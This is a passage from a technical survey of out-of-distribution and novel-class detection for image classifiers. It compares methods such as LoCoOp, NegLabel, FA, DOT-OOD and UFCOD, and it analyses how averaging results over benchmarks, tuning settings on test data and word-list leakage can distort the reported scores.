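*LoCoOp* adds a substitute for novel images to training, using patches from photographs of the known classes. CLIP's image encoder produces a vector for each small patch of an image as well as one for the whole. *LoCoOp* treats patches that don't show the labelled class, such as the grass behind a dog, as novel and trains the prompt so that no class name fits them better than any other. PEELER does much the same with whole images from classes treated as unseen during training.

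With 16 images per class, *LoCoOp* reports an AUROC of 92.7% with the MCM score and 93.5% with GL-MCM, which adds the best match between any single patch and a class name. The paper warns that learning to ignore grass can lower accuracy, because grass is a useful clue that an animal is a dog, and it reports lower accuracy than CoOp's at 16 shots. In a rerun by Lu, Lai and colleagues, *LoCoOp* was slightly more accurate than CoOp, at 71.5% against 71.0%.

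### Negative words and prompts

MCM can only compare a fox with names that don't fit it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, also compare it with thousands of other words. Their method, NegLabel, needs no labelled images and works in three steps:

1. Take nouns and adjectives from WordNet and compute CLIP's text vector for each.
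2. Measure how far each word is from the known names, and keep the 10,000 farthest words.
3. Score an image by the share of its total similarity that goes to the known names.

With $n_j(x)$ for the similarity to negative word $j$, the score is

$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k(x)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{n_j(x)/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is 0.01, so a similarity 0.01 higher counts 2.7 times as much. NegLabel divides the words into 100 groups, computes this score for each group and averages the results. The distance in step 2 is the distance from the word within which 5% of the known names lie, roughly the distance to the word's 50th-nearest known name. This prevents one unusual class from determining whether a word stays on the list, but a word very close to a single known name can also stay.

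Average AUROC rose from 90.8% for MCM to 94.2%. With 10,000 random words it was 92.0%. Jiang and colleagues explain the value of a long list with a simple model, in which each word matches a known image with probability $p_1$ and a novel one with a slightly higher probability $p_2$. If matches are independent, the number of matches is approximately normal for large $M$, and counting them gives

$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

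For $p_1=1\%$ and $p_2=1.2\%$, the model predicts an AUROC of 67% with 1,000 words and 91% with 10,000. It eventually becomes inaccurate as more words are added, because later words overlap in meaning with earlier ones and lie closer to the known names. In the experiments, AUROC was 91.6% with 1,000 words, peaked at 10,000 words and fell to 92.7% with 50,000.

NegPrompt, from *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), learns its negative prompts instead of looking them up. It first learns ordinary prompts and freezes them, then trains several negative prompts for each known class, using only images from those classes. One loss pushes the negative prompts away from the images, a second keeps them from drifting so far that they match nothing, and a third keeps them different from one another. In their comparison, Lu, Lai and colleagues report an AUROC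 for NegPrompt of 90.6% with 16 images per class and 81.1% with one, no better than MCM.

### When the list contains the answer

A list of negative words can include the names of the test's unseen classes. Jiang and colleagues write that a large word database covers "almost all common concepts and entities worldwide". Their selection rule compares words only with the names of the known classes, so nothing in it would remove "fox" if foxes were the unseen class.

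The effect of one such word depends on how the negative words are grouped. Suppose a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.27 to "dog", negligible similarity to the other known names, and 0.20 to every negative word. Adding "fox" to the negative words, with a similarity of 0.30, would cut a score computed over all 10,000 words together from 0.10 to 0.03. With 100 groups, the word affects only one group, and the average score falls from 0.92 to 0.91. A single exact name therefore has little effect on the grouped score, though dozens of related words could lower it a lot.

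The results on iNaturalist fit this explanation. NegLabel reached an AUROC of 99.5% there, against 94.6% for MCM. With only the 200 words farthest from the known names, it reached 99.2%, compared with 96.7% for 200 random words. On SUN, random words did better, at 92.9% against 89.8% for the farthest words. WordNet lists thousands of plants, so the farthest words probably include many plant names, which would help with photographs of plants but not of rooms.

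Whether this counts as a leak depends on the use. A photo service could use NegLabel as it stands, because anyone can download WordNet and most things that people photograph have a name in it. A factory that wants to catch a new kind of defect may have no word for it. Jiang and colleagues distinguish their method from a 2021 approach that gave CLIP the names of the unseen classes outright, which is clearly a greater advantage.

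*Unknown Text Learning for CLIP-based Few-shot Open-Set Recognition* draws 1,000 extra words from the class names of ImageNet-21K and uses their WordNet identifiers to exclude any related to the unseen classes. This makes the test cleaner, but a deployed system couldn't do the same because nobody would know which words to exclude. According to the paper, the extra words are unnecessary when there are many known class names, as with ImageNet. Lu, Lai and colleagues avoid word lists and compare their method mainly with others that also avoid them. For a method that uses a list, the most informative check would be to report AUROC with and without the names of the test classes in it.

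### Two recent gains

FA, the method of Lu, Lai and colleagues, keeps CoOp's learned prompt but makes it compete with the original "a photo of a". Let $f_j$ be an image's similarity to the learned prompt for class $j$ and $o_j$ its similarity to the original one. For an image of class $c$, training minimises

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{f_c/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/\tau}+m\sum_j e^{o_j/\tau}}$$

With $m=0$ this is CoOp. FA uses $m=3$, so the learned prompt has to fit known images better than the original prompt does. This is meant to make the learned prompt pick up visual details of the known classes that novel images lack.

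Compared with SCT, a 2024 refinement of *LoCoOp*, FA raised average AUROC from 92.01% to 93.26% and cut FPR95 from 31.62% to 27.81% with one image per class. With 16 images per class, AUROC rose only from 93.31% to 93.82%. Most of the 1-shot gain came from Textures, where AUROC rose by 4.7 points, while on SUN it fell by 1.4. Lu, Lai and colleagues attribute the weak SUN result to images of known classes in that dataset.

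*A Novel Fine-Tuned CLIP-OOD Detection Method with Double Loss Constraint* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces DOT-OOD, which retrains the deeper layers of both CLIP encoders on 16 images per class. One loss pulls each image towards its class name, and another pushes images of different classes apart. Before computing either loss, DOT-OOD uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two distributions, to fit the image vector more closely to the text vector. Its average AUROC was 96.57%, compared with a published 94.48% for Local-Prompt, a 2025 method that learns prompts for parts of an image.

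The two-point gain in AUROC, from 94.48% to 96.57%, is large relative to the errors that remained. The share of pairs in the wrong order fell by about 38%, from 5.52% to 3.43%. FPR95 fell from 24.5% to 14.1%.

Not all of that improvement comes from DOT-OOD's training. Lu, Guo and colleagues score images with CSP, a 2024 method that extends NegLabel's word list with modified names of broad categories, while Local-Prompt has no such list. CSP already had an AUROC of 95.76% on an unmodified CLIP. The table compares DOT-OOD with several starting points and adds FA's results, all at 16 shots unless marked otherwise.

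| Comparison | AUROC | Wrongly ordered pairs | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCT → FA, 1-shot | 92.01% → 93.26% | 7.99% → 6.74% | 16% |
| SCT → FA | 93.31% → 93.82% | 6.69% → 6.18% | 8% |
| Local-Prompt → DOT-OOD with CSP | 94.48% → 96.57% | 5.52% → 3.43% | 38% |
| CSP alone → DOT-OOD with CSP | 95.76% → 96.57% | 4.24% → 3.43% | 19% |
| NegLabel alone → DOT-OOD with NegLabel | 94.21% → 96.20% | 5.79% → 3.80% | 34% |
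| GL-MCM alone → DOT-OOD with GL-MCM | 90.90% → 91.36% | 9.10% → 8.64% | 5% |
| MCM alone → DOT-OOD with MCM | 90.63% → 92.14% | 9.37% → 7.86% | 16% |

With the score held fixed, the training removed 5% to 34% of the wrongly ordered pairs, depending on which score was used. That is still a real improvement, because retraining can make detection worse. When Lu, Guo and colleagues retrained CLIP with only the usual classification loss, AUROC with CSP was 95.39%, slightly lower than without retraining.

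The choice of score made an even larger difference in *Intra-Image Mining and Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching* (Chen, Fang and Xue, 2026). The training method, IIM, sorts the patches of each labelled image by how well they fit the class name. It uses the 50 best as examples of the class and the next 50 as examples of something novel. The score, S-MCM, adds two terms to MCM. With $s_{hc}$ for the similarity between patch $h$ and class $c$, they are the averages of the 50 highest values of

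$$\frac{e^{s_{hc}}}{\sum_{c'}e^{s_{hc'}}+\sum_{n}e^{s_{hn}}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{P}{C}\cdot\frac{e^{s_{hc}}}{\sum_{h'}e^{s_{h'c}}}$$

where $n$ runs over learned negative prompts, $P$ is the number of patches and $C$ the number of known classes. The first fraction is high if a patch fits one class name much better than the others. The second is high if a class name fits one patch much better than the rest of the image.

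Switching from GL-MCM to S-MCM on the same trained model raised AUROC from 92.1% to 95.3%, a gain about six times as large as FA's 16-shot gain over SCT. *Mitigating the Modality Gap* (Wang, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain from a similar change. With 100 known ImageNet classes, adding the average image of each class to MCM as a second prototype raised AUROC from 94.5% to 95.8% without any training.

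### How much room the test leaves

DOT-OOD's AUROC on iNaturalist is 99.71%. A perfect detector would score only 0.29 points higher, which would raise the average over the four datasets by 0.07. The standard deviation between FA's training runs was 0.11 points at 16 shots and 0.27 at 1 shot, so we can no longer tell the best methods apart by their iNaturalist scores. Tests with narrower sets of known classes leave even less room for improvement. With car models as the known classes, MCM already had an AUROC of 99.89%, and NegLabel reached 99.99%.

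Results can also differ between papers by more than the gains those papers report. Chen and colleagues reran Local-Prompt and got 93.58%, 0.9 points below the published figure that Lu, Guo and colleagues used. That figure is for Local-Prompt combined with *LoCoOp*, which may explain part of the difference.

Places leaves more room for improvement, but gains there are harder to interpret. Bitterwolf and colleagues found a known class in 59.5% of the Places images they sampled. If those images scored like other known images, AUROC could not exceed about 70%, yet DOT-OOD reached 94.25%. Even if it ranked every novel image perfectly, it must have ranked the images containing a known class below ordinary known images in about 90% of pairs. DOT-OOD is apparently good at rejecting a photograph of a room that contains a known piece of furniture. That may be the right decision if the label should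 describe the whole scene, but it is not detecting an unseen object.

Changing the known classes can restore some room for AUROC to improve. Chen and colleagues split ImageNet into its first 500 classes, mostly natural, and its last 500, mostly man-made, and tested each half against the same four novel datasets.

| Method | First 500 classes | Last 500 classes |
|---|---|---|
| MCM, no labelled images | 96.8% | 88.6% |
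| *LoCoOp*, 16-shot | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Local-Prompt, 16-shot | 98.1% | 91.6% |
| IIM with S-MCM, 16-shot | 98.7% | 93.8% |

IIM beats Local-Prompt by 0.5 points on the first half and 2.2 on the second. Chen and colleagues attribute the second half's difficulty to its class names, whose text vectors lie closer together. The novel images may also contribute, because SUN and Places show rooms, streets and buildings, which have more in common with furniture and vehicles than with animals. Some of these pictures also contain man-made objects from classes in the second half, so they are mislabelled as novel only when the second half is the known set.

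Lu, Lai and colleagues found far more room for improvement when the known classes were types of land use in satellite images. With the MCM score and 16 images per class, CoOp had an AUROC of 48%, about the same as guessing, while FA had 91%.

### Fewer labelled examples

*Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2023) measured how detection worsens as labelled examples become fewer. It used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, without a text encoder, and the same four novel datasets. The table shows the AUROC of the energy score after full fine-tuning, which changes the whole network, and after linear probing, which trains only a new final layer.

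| Images per class | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.1% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 89.9% |
| 8 | 86.2% | 90.9% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 91.2% |
| All | 91.1% | 91.7% |

Most of the loss at two images per class comes from the way the network was trained. The two kinds of training differ by less than a point with all the data, but by more than 18 with two images per class. Dong and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning on so few images overwrites general knowledge from pretraining. In support, they report that nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of about 86% before fine-tuning and 76% after full fine-tuning with two images per class.

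The ranking of the scores also changed with the amount of training data. After full fine-tuning, the energy score ranked last of six with two images per class and first with all the data. A method that ranks first at 16 shots may therefore not rank first at two.

Results on the four novel datasets also understate how much AUROC can fall when there are few examples. Dong and colleagues describe these datasets as differing from ImageNet mainly in appearance. In a second test, which they consider harder because it involves a shift in meaning, the known classes came from CIFAR-100 and the novel images from TinyImageNet. The linear probe's AUROC fell from 84.8% with all the data to 64.6% with two images per class, a loss of 20 points compared with four in the first test. When the known classes were 101 kinds of food and the novel images came from the original four datasets, the linear probe reached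 an AUROC of 99.6% with two images per class, although it labelled fewer than half of the food pictures correctly.

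## Why an average over benchmarks can mislead

Most papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection summarize their results as an average. DOT-OOD's 96.57% is the mean of four AUROCs, one for each novel dataset, and OSLO's 74.9% is a mean over many episodes. DOT-OOD's average equals the AUROC of a single test that mixes the four novel datasets in equal proportion, but OSLO's doesn't correspond to any single test because the known classes change from one episode to the next.

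### When the known images stay the same

Take one detector, one set of known images and $D$ novel datasets. Let $F(t)$ be the share of known images with a familiarity score above $t$, counting ties as half. The AUROC for a dataset is the average of $F(t)$ over the scores of its images. If each dataset supplies the same share of a mixture, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{mix}}=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\text{mix}}[F(t)]=\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim d}[F(t)]$$

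$$\phantom{\text{AUROC}_{\text{mix}}}=\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\text{AUROC}_d$$

So the mean AUROC equals the AUROC against an equal mixture of the datasets. If the datasets have unequal shares $w_d$, the AUROC against the mixture is the weighted mean $\sum_d w_d\,\text{AUROC}_d$, by the same argument. Pooling all the images usually produces unequal shares. For example, the CIFAR-100 test set has 10,000 images and the full Textures dataset has 5,640, so CIFAR-100 would make up 64% of a pool of the two.

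An average over benchmarks gives each dataset equal weight, so a group of similar datasets can make up a large share of the result. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tests CIFAR-10 classifiers on eight novel datasets. Four of them contain photographs of scenes: iSUN, Places365, and cropped and resized versions of LSUN. Suppose a new detector gains 2 points of AUROC on each scene dataset and loses 1 point on each of the other four. Its average rises by 0.5 points. If the four scene datasets counted as one, the average would fall by 0.4 points.

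### When the known images change

The average AUROC can differ from the pooled AUROC when the tests use different known images. Suppose the known images in episode A score 0.9 and 0.8 and the novel ones 0.7 and 0.6, while in episode B the known images score 0.5 and 0.4 and the novel ones 0.3 and 0.2. Each episode has an AUROC of 1.00, so the average is also 1.00. Pooling the scores gives 16 pairs of known and novel images, and in four of them a known image from episode B scores below a novel image from episode A. The pooled AUROC is therefore 12/16, or 0.75.

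With $E$ episodes of equal size, let $A_{ij}$ be the AUROC of the known images in episode $i$ against the novel images in episode $j$. Then

$$\text{pooled AUROC}=\frac{1}{E^2}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\sum_{j=1}^{E}A_{ij}\qquad\text{average AUROC}=\frac1E\sum_{i=1}^{E}A_{ii}$$

For 600 episodes, the pooled figure covers 360,000 combinations and the average covers 600 of them.

The more useful figure depends on how the system sets its threshold. The average is more realistic for a photo service that can choose a good threshold for each user's friend list, and the pooled figure is more realistic for one that uses the same threshold for all users. Huang and colleagues found that the best threshold varied widely between episodes.

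Standardising the scores within each episode can close the gap. In episode A, the known scores have a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Subtracting this mean and dividing by this standard deviation turns the known scores into 1 and −1 and the novel scores into −3 and −5. Episode B gives the same four numbers, so the pooled AUROC rises to 1.00. A real system would have to estimate the mean and standard deviation from the labelled images, which is hard with one image per class.

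### A lead of 0.6 points

A recent comparison of two detectors based on diffusion models shows how much an average can hide. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image so that it can generate new images by removing noise step by step. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) introduced DiffPath, which follows an image along the path that turns it into noise. DiffPath measures how fast the path changes and how sharply it bends, then checks how common those values are among known training images. It uses the same diffusion model, trained on the CelebA face dataset, for every set of known images.

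Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, reduce the path to two numbers. Their method, UFCOD, adds noise to the image at ten levels and obtains the model's noise prediction $\epsilon_t$ at each level $t$. It then computes

$$f_1=\sum_t\lVert\epsilon_t\rVert^2\qquad f_2=\sum_t\lVert\epsilon_{t+1}-\epsilon_t\rVert^2$$

With $f(x)$ for the pair of numbers for image $x$, and $f^{(i)}$ for the pair for known reference image $i$, the familiarity score is

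$$S(x)=T\log\sum_{i}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert f(x)-f^{(i)}\rVert}{T}\right)$$

This is a smoothed version of the negative distance to the nearest reference image, with $T=0.5$. UFCOD needs only 80 to 150 unlabelled reference images, while DiffPath uses the whole training set of known images.

Li and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.937 for UFCOD and 0.931 for DiffPath over 12 pairs of datasets.

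| Known | Novel | DiffPath | UFCOD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.910 | 0.951 | +0.041 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.897 | 0.965 | +0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.590 | 0.547 | −0.043 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.923 | 0.883 | −0.040 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.939 | 0.973 | +0.034 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.979 | 0.999 | +0.020 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.953 | 0.974 | +0.021 |
| SVHN | Textures | 0.981 | 0.969 | −0.012 |
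| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.995 | −0.003 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.991 | −0.007 |
| CelebA | Textures | 0.999 | 0.996 | −0.003 |

CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is the pair closest to a pure change of class, because both are sets of small object photographs with the same source and format. UFCOD's AUROC on this pair is 0.547, only a little better than guessing. If its scores were normally distributed, a threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 images would also accept about 93% of the CIFAR-100 images. On the same assumption, DiffPath would accept about 91%. The plain likelihood of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 reached 0.555, slightly above UFCOD, though it mostly fails on the other CIFAR-10 pairs.

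On the other 11 pairs, UFCOD averages 0.972 and DiffPath 0.962. Those pairs add 0.010 to UFCOD's lead in the overall average, and the CIFAR-100 pair subtracts 0.004. Most of the lead comes from one pair, CIFAR-10 against CelebA. Without that pair, the two averages differ by less than 0.001.

CelebA appears in six of the 12 pairs, and the diffusion model was trained on it. On the other six pairs, both methods average 0.883. When Heng and colleagues replaced the CelebA model with one trained on ImageNet, DiffPath's average fell from 0.931 to 0.850, a drop they attribute mainly to the pairs involving CelebA.

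The mixture identity applies within each group of four pairs that share their known images. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, UFCOD has an AUROC of 0.837 against an equal mixture of the four novel datasets, and DiffPath has 0.830. If CIFAR-100 supplied more than about 35% of the novel images, and the other three datasets shared the rest equally, DiffPath would have the higher AUROC. Which method scores higher therefore depends on what share of the novel inputs belong to classes similar to the known ones.

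UFCOD's results look stronger in the paper's text than in its table. Li and colleagues write that UFCOD is best on seven tasks, but in the table it is best on five and tied for best on another. They also give an AUROC of 0.954 on Textures, where the table has 0.883, and in one passage they give 77.4% on CIFAR-100 instead of 54.7%. Only the lower figures are consistent with the published average of 0.937. Elsewhere they report the 54.7% plainly and recommend other methods or extra training for near-OOD tests.

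Matching DiffPath using about 100 known images is still useful, and so is UFCOD's final step, which standardises its scores. This step moved the mean score of known images from −2.17 to 0.08 for CIFAR-10 and from −2.45 to −0.12 for SVHN. That makes a shared threshold more practical, but it leaves the average AUROC unchanged because it doesn't alter the order of scores within any pair of datasets. It also doesn't help with CIFAR-100 images, whose scores overlap almost completely with those of CIFAR-10.

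### Easy tests and hard tests

When scores on most tests are close to 100%, an average can make a large difference on the hard tests look small. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 11 pairs of known and novel data. The table shows the share of novel images that two of the detectors caught when they flagged 5% of the known images as novel. This share equals 100% minus FPR95. The fDBD score estimates how far an image's representation lies from the classifier's decision boundaries. The network had also trained on some novel classes, but not the ones in the test.

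| Known / novel | fDBD | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 68.3% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-10 / TinyImageNet | 82.3% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 20.5% | 29.1% |
| CIFAR-100, split into known and unseen classes | 31.8% | 41.3% |
| Mean of the other seven pairs | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Mean of all 11 | 82.0% | 84.2% |

The Mahalanobis distance leads by 8 to 9.5 points on three of the four hard pairs, but by only 2.2 points on average. The 84% average also describes each individual test poorly. Someone who expected unfamiliar classes from the same source would find the 41% figure more useful.

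When AUROC is near 100%, a small difference in it can mean a large relative difference in errors. With CelebA as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one, UFCOD ranks 0.5% of pairs in the wrong order and DiffPath 0.2%. UFCOD makes two and a half times as many errors, but the difference lowers its overall average by only 0.00025. Such a difference matters only if it would also appear with other images, and a single run can't show whether it would.

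### Settings chosen on the test data

A reported average can also be too high because researchers used the tests in it to design the method. Li and colleagues compared six sets of features, six ways to choose the reference images and six ways to weight the distances. They judged each by AUROC with CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the known sets, and those two are the known sets in eight of the 12 pairs in the final average.

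The choice of features changed the average by more than UFCOD's lead over DiffPath. The average for CIFAR-10 and SVHN was 87.4% with six features and 90.8% with the two that UFCOD uses. If the CelebA results stayed the same, the six-feature version would average about 91.5% over all 12 pairs, below DiffPath.

Li and colleagues give a theoretical argument for these two features. In a simplified model where novel images only increase the variance of Gaussian noise, the sum of squares is the most efficient way to estimate that variance. They may have chosen the features for that reason and used the comparison only as a check. However, they describe $T=0.5$ as "empirically optimal".

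Picking the highest-scoring of several options inflates the reported score, even if all the options are equally good. Suppose six options have the same true performance, and each one's test average varies independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of the six averages will be about 0.63 points above the true value, which is as much as UFCOD's lead.

Researchers can keep test images out of the choice of settings by using other data. The usual mini-ImageNet split, for instance, sets aside 16 classes for this purpose. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier choose settings without any novel images. They pick the values that best separate a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones on validation images of known classes, though these values may not be the best for detecting novelty.

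### Variation from the held-back classes

The result for a single dataset can also depend on which of its classes the test holds back. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues propose measuring this variation with a form of cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. Their framework, DCV-ROOD, divides known and novel data differently:

- It spreads the images of each known class over all the parts, in equal proportions.
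- It keeps all the images of a novel class in the same part, so a detector that trains on examples of novelty never trains on a class from its own test.

If the classes have a hierarchy, DCV-ROOD uses it to prevent splits that are easy by chance. If the known classes include cocker spaniels and Labradors, for example, birds would be easy to reject, while huskies would be much harder. DCV-ROOD makes a fixed share of the classes in every broader group unseen. CIFAR-100 has 20 groups of five classes, so a share of 40% would make two classes in each group unseen, and every unseen class would have three known classes in its group.

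To check the framework, Urrea-Castaño and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times with random splits and recorded which differences between detectors were statistically significant. They then ran the cross-validation ten times. Differences in AUROC that were significant in the 100 repetitions were also significant in an average of 9.2 of the ten runs. Pairs of detectors without a significant difference in the 100 repetitions appeared to differ in an average of 0.9 runs.

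Cross-validation can therefore replace most of the repetitions, with much less computation. But both procedures use the same datasets, so their agreement doesn't show that the datasets resemble the novel inputs a system will receive in use.

With CIFAR-100 as the known set, fDBD detected 18% of TinyImageNet images before the network trained on other TinyImageNet classes and 100% afterwards. When the unseen classes came from CIFAR-100 itself, the same kind of training raised the share only from 28% to 32%. The network probably learned to recognise the look of TinyImageNet images, which doesn't help when known and unseen classes come from the same dataset. An average over the two tests would rise from 23% to 66% and look like a general improvement.

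### Ranks instead of averages

Some researchers rank the detectors on each test and average the ranks, which is useful when a metric's scale differs between datasets. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier use AURC and AUGRC, which both depend on the share of novel images in a test. For their CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best AUGRC was 0.088 on Textures and 0.287 on SVHN, so SVHN could dominate an average simply because it has more images.

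The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. With $k$ detectors, every average rank would be close to $m=(k+1)/2$ if they were all equally good. For $N$ tests and an average rank $\bar R_j$ for detector $j$, the statistic measures how far the ranks lie from $m$:

$$Q=\frac{N\sum_j(\bar R_j-m)^2}{k(k+1)/12}$$

Across the 12 pairs above, UFCOD ranks first five times, second six times and ties once, which counts as a rank of 1.5. Its average rank is 1.54 and DiffPath's is 1.46, so DiffPath is now slightly ahead. $Q$ is 0.08, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the test doesn't show that either method is better. Even this result overstates the evidence for a difference, because the test assumes independent results and many of the 12 pairs share datasets.

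Claros Olivares and Brockmeier apply the test to 22 familiarity scores. They use 280 trained copies of a convolutional network (VGG-13) trained from scratch and 40 of a pretrained vision transformer. The known classes come from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the 20 broader groups of CIFAR-100, or TinyImageNet. They use CLIP to measure four distances between each novel dataset and the known images, then use a clustering algorithm to sort the novel datasets into near, middle and far groups. The novelty tests exclude known images that the classifier got wrong.

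If the Friedman test finds a difference, a follow-up test compares each pair of scores. The researchers then look for the largest groups in which no two scores differ significantly. These groups can overlap. If A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, then A and B form one group and B and C another. The paper reports the top group instead of a single winner. The 22 scores make 231 pairs, and the latest version of the paper doesn't correct its main results for multiple comparisons, so a few scores may have missed a top group by chance.

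No score was in the top group in every comparison. Scores based on the classifier's probabilities, such as softmax and GEN, were best at separating right answers from wrong ones on known classes with both networks. The best scores for detecting novelty varied. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, fDBD alone led on the far datasets for the convolutional network, while ViM and a related score, Residual, led for the transformer. ViM and Residual both use the part of the representation that is unusual in training images.

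Pooling the tests hid some of these differences. In the tests with the transformer and CIFAR-100, eight scores tied for first when Claros Olivares and Brockmeier merged SVHN, Textures and Places365 into one far group, as OpenOOD does. When they used separate middle and far groups, one score led the middle group and only ViM and Residual led the far group. The version with separate groups also includes iSUN and LSUN, so the comparison isn't exact, but the merged group clearly combined tests with different winners.

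Ranks don't show how much better one detector scores than another. A detector that wins 11 tests by 0.1 points and loses the twelfth by 40 has an excellent average rank. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that their groups don't show how large the differences are.

An average rank also depends on which other detectors are in the comparison. Suppose detectors A and B have AUROCs of 90% and 89% on one dataset and 70% and 80% on another. Each ranks first once, so both have an average rank of 1.5. If a third detector, C, is included with AUROCs of 50% and 75%, A drops to third on the second dataset and its average rank becomes 2. B's stays at 1.5, so B is now ahead even though neither detector's AUROCs have changed. Ranks don't solve the problem of similar datasets either, since two versions of LSUN still count as two datasets.

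### Worst cases and full results

Reporting the lowest AUROC gives a more cautious summary. If the known images stay the same, the AUROC against any mixture of the tested datasets is a weighted mean, and a weighted mean can't be lower than its smallest term:

$$\min_{w}\sum_d w_d\,\text{AUROC}_d=\min_d\text{AUROC}_d$$

A method's lowest AUROC across the benchmark datasets is a lower bound on its AUROC for any mixture of them, but not for a new dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, the lowest AUROC is 0.547 for UFCOD and 0.590 for DiffPath. Unlike the averages, these figures clearly show that neither method can reliably detect unseen classes that resemble the known ones.

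The minimum can also mislead, because one bad dataset can determine it. Most of the Places images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked show a known class, so Places could set the minimum for every good detector. The minimum would then reflect labelling errors more than detector quality. Comparing worst cases makes sense only after someone has checked the images.

The lowest AUROC among 600 few-shot episodes would mostly reflect an unlucky draw, so a low percentile is more informative. TANE's 1-shot AUROC averages 72.4%, with a standard deviation of about 9 points between episodes. If the results are roughly normal, one episode in twenty would fall below about 58%. A user with only one set of known classes could get such an episode.

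A single number is still convenient for sorting the roughly 40 methods in a benchmark such as *OpenOOD v1.5*, and an average is less sensitive to one faulty dataset than a minimum. Separate averages for near and far tests keep most of that convenience and prevent easy datasets from hiding poor results on unseen classes that resemble the known ones. But a table of 12 results takes up little space, and readers can use it to compute the average. They can also use it to find the minimum, rank the methods on each dataset, or weight the results to match the novel inputs they expect, which they can't do with the average alone.

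## Why better representations raise the scores

A detector's AUROC can rise without a change to its familiarity score if the underlying network improves. Vaze and colleagues argued in 2021 that this explains most of the progress on open-set tests. They trained a plain softmax classifier and two versions of ARPL, an open-set method that learns a point for each class to represent everything unlike that class. On the classic splits, they found a correlation of 0.95 between closed-set accuracy and AUROC.

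Part of that correlation comes from pooling datasets. MNIST is easy for both classification and detection, while TinyImageNet is hard for both, so the two scores would correlate across datasets even if better training didn't improve detection. Better evidence comes from TinyImageNet alone, where Vaze and colleagues improved the training of one network step by step and found a correlation of 0.93.

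| Training on TinyImageNet | Accuracy | AUROC (maximum logit) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes over the data | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 passes, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger distortion of the training images | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 passes | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

Accuracy and AUROC rise together, but not in proportion. The first change added 13 points of accuracy and 5 of AUROC. Warm-up and label smoothing, which trains the network toward targets below full confidence, added almost as much AUROC but less than 2 points of accuracy.

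Better training also helped the specialised methods and removed most of the differences between them. Neal and colleagues' method had raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 by about 2 points over the softmax score. With better training, its AUROC rose another 17 points to 87.2%, but a softmax classifier with better training reached 90.1%. The stronger version of ARPL, retrained in the same way, was within 0.03 points of the maximum logit on average over the six classic tests.

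On ImageNet, the correlation across network designs was 0.88 for the hard unseen classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Within the ResNet family, it was about 1 for both.

### The calibration argument

Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its confidence equals its chance of being right. With $\hat y$ for the predicted class, $y$ for the true one and $f(x)$ for the confidence,

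$$P(\hat y=y\mid f(x)=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p$$

They argue that with unlimited data, the usual training loss is lowest for a perfectly calibrated classifier. A classifier with a lower test error is probably closer to that ideal, so its confidence should be a better guide to its mistakes. They conclude that if low confidence also indicates a new class, the more accurate classifier should be better at detecting new classes.

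The last step doesn't follow from the others, because the definition of calibration covers only known inputs. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs has a confidence of 0.9 on every cat and dog and labels 90% of them correctly. It is perfectly calibrated, whatever its confidence on foxes. But the AUROC for detecting foxes is 100% if that confidence is 0.5 and 0% if it is 0.95.

Calibration can also improve without any effect on AUROC, because correcting an overconfident 0.99 to 0.9 need not change the order of the scores.

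*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) likewise does not treat calibration on known data as a guide to behaviour under shift, and tests detection separately. It compares methods for training a final layer on the same fixed representation from the image model DINOv3. With CIFAR-100 as the known set and house numbers as the novel images, the best method had an FPR95 of 17.9%, compared with 25.6% and 27.6% for two others. Its accuracy was only 0.3 points above the next best.

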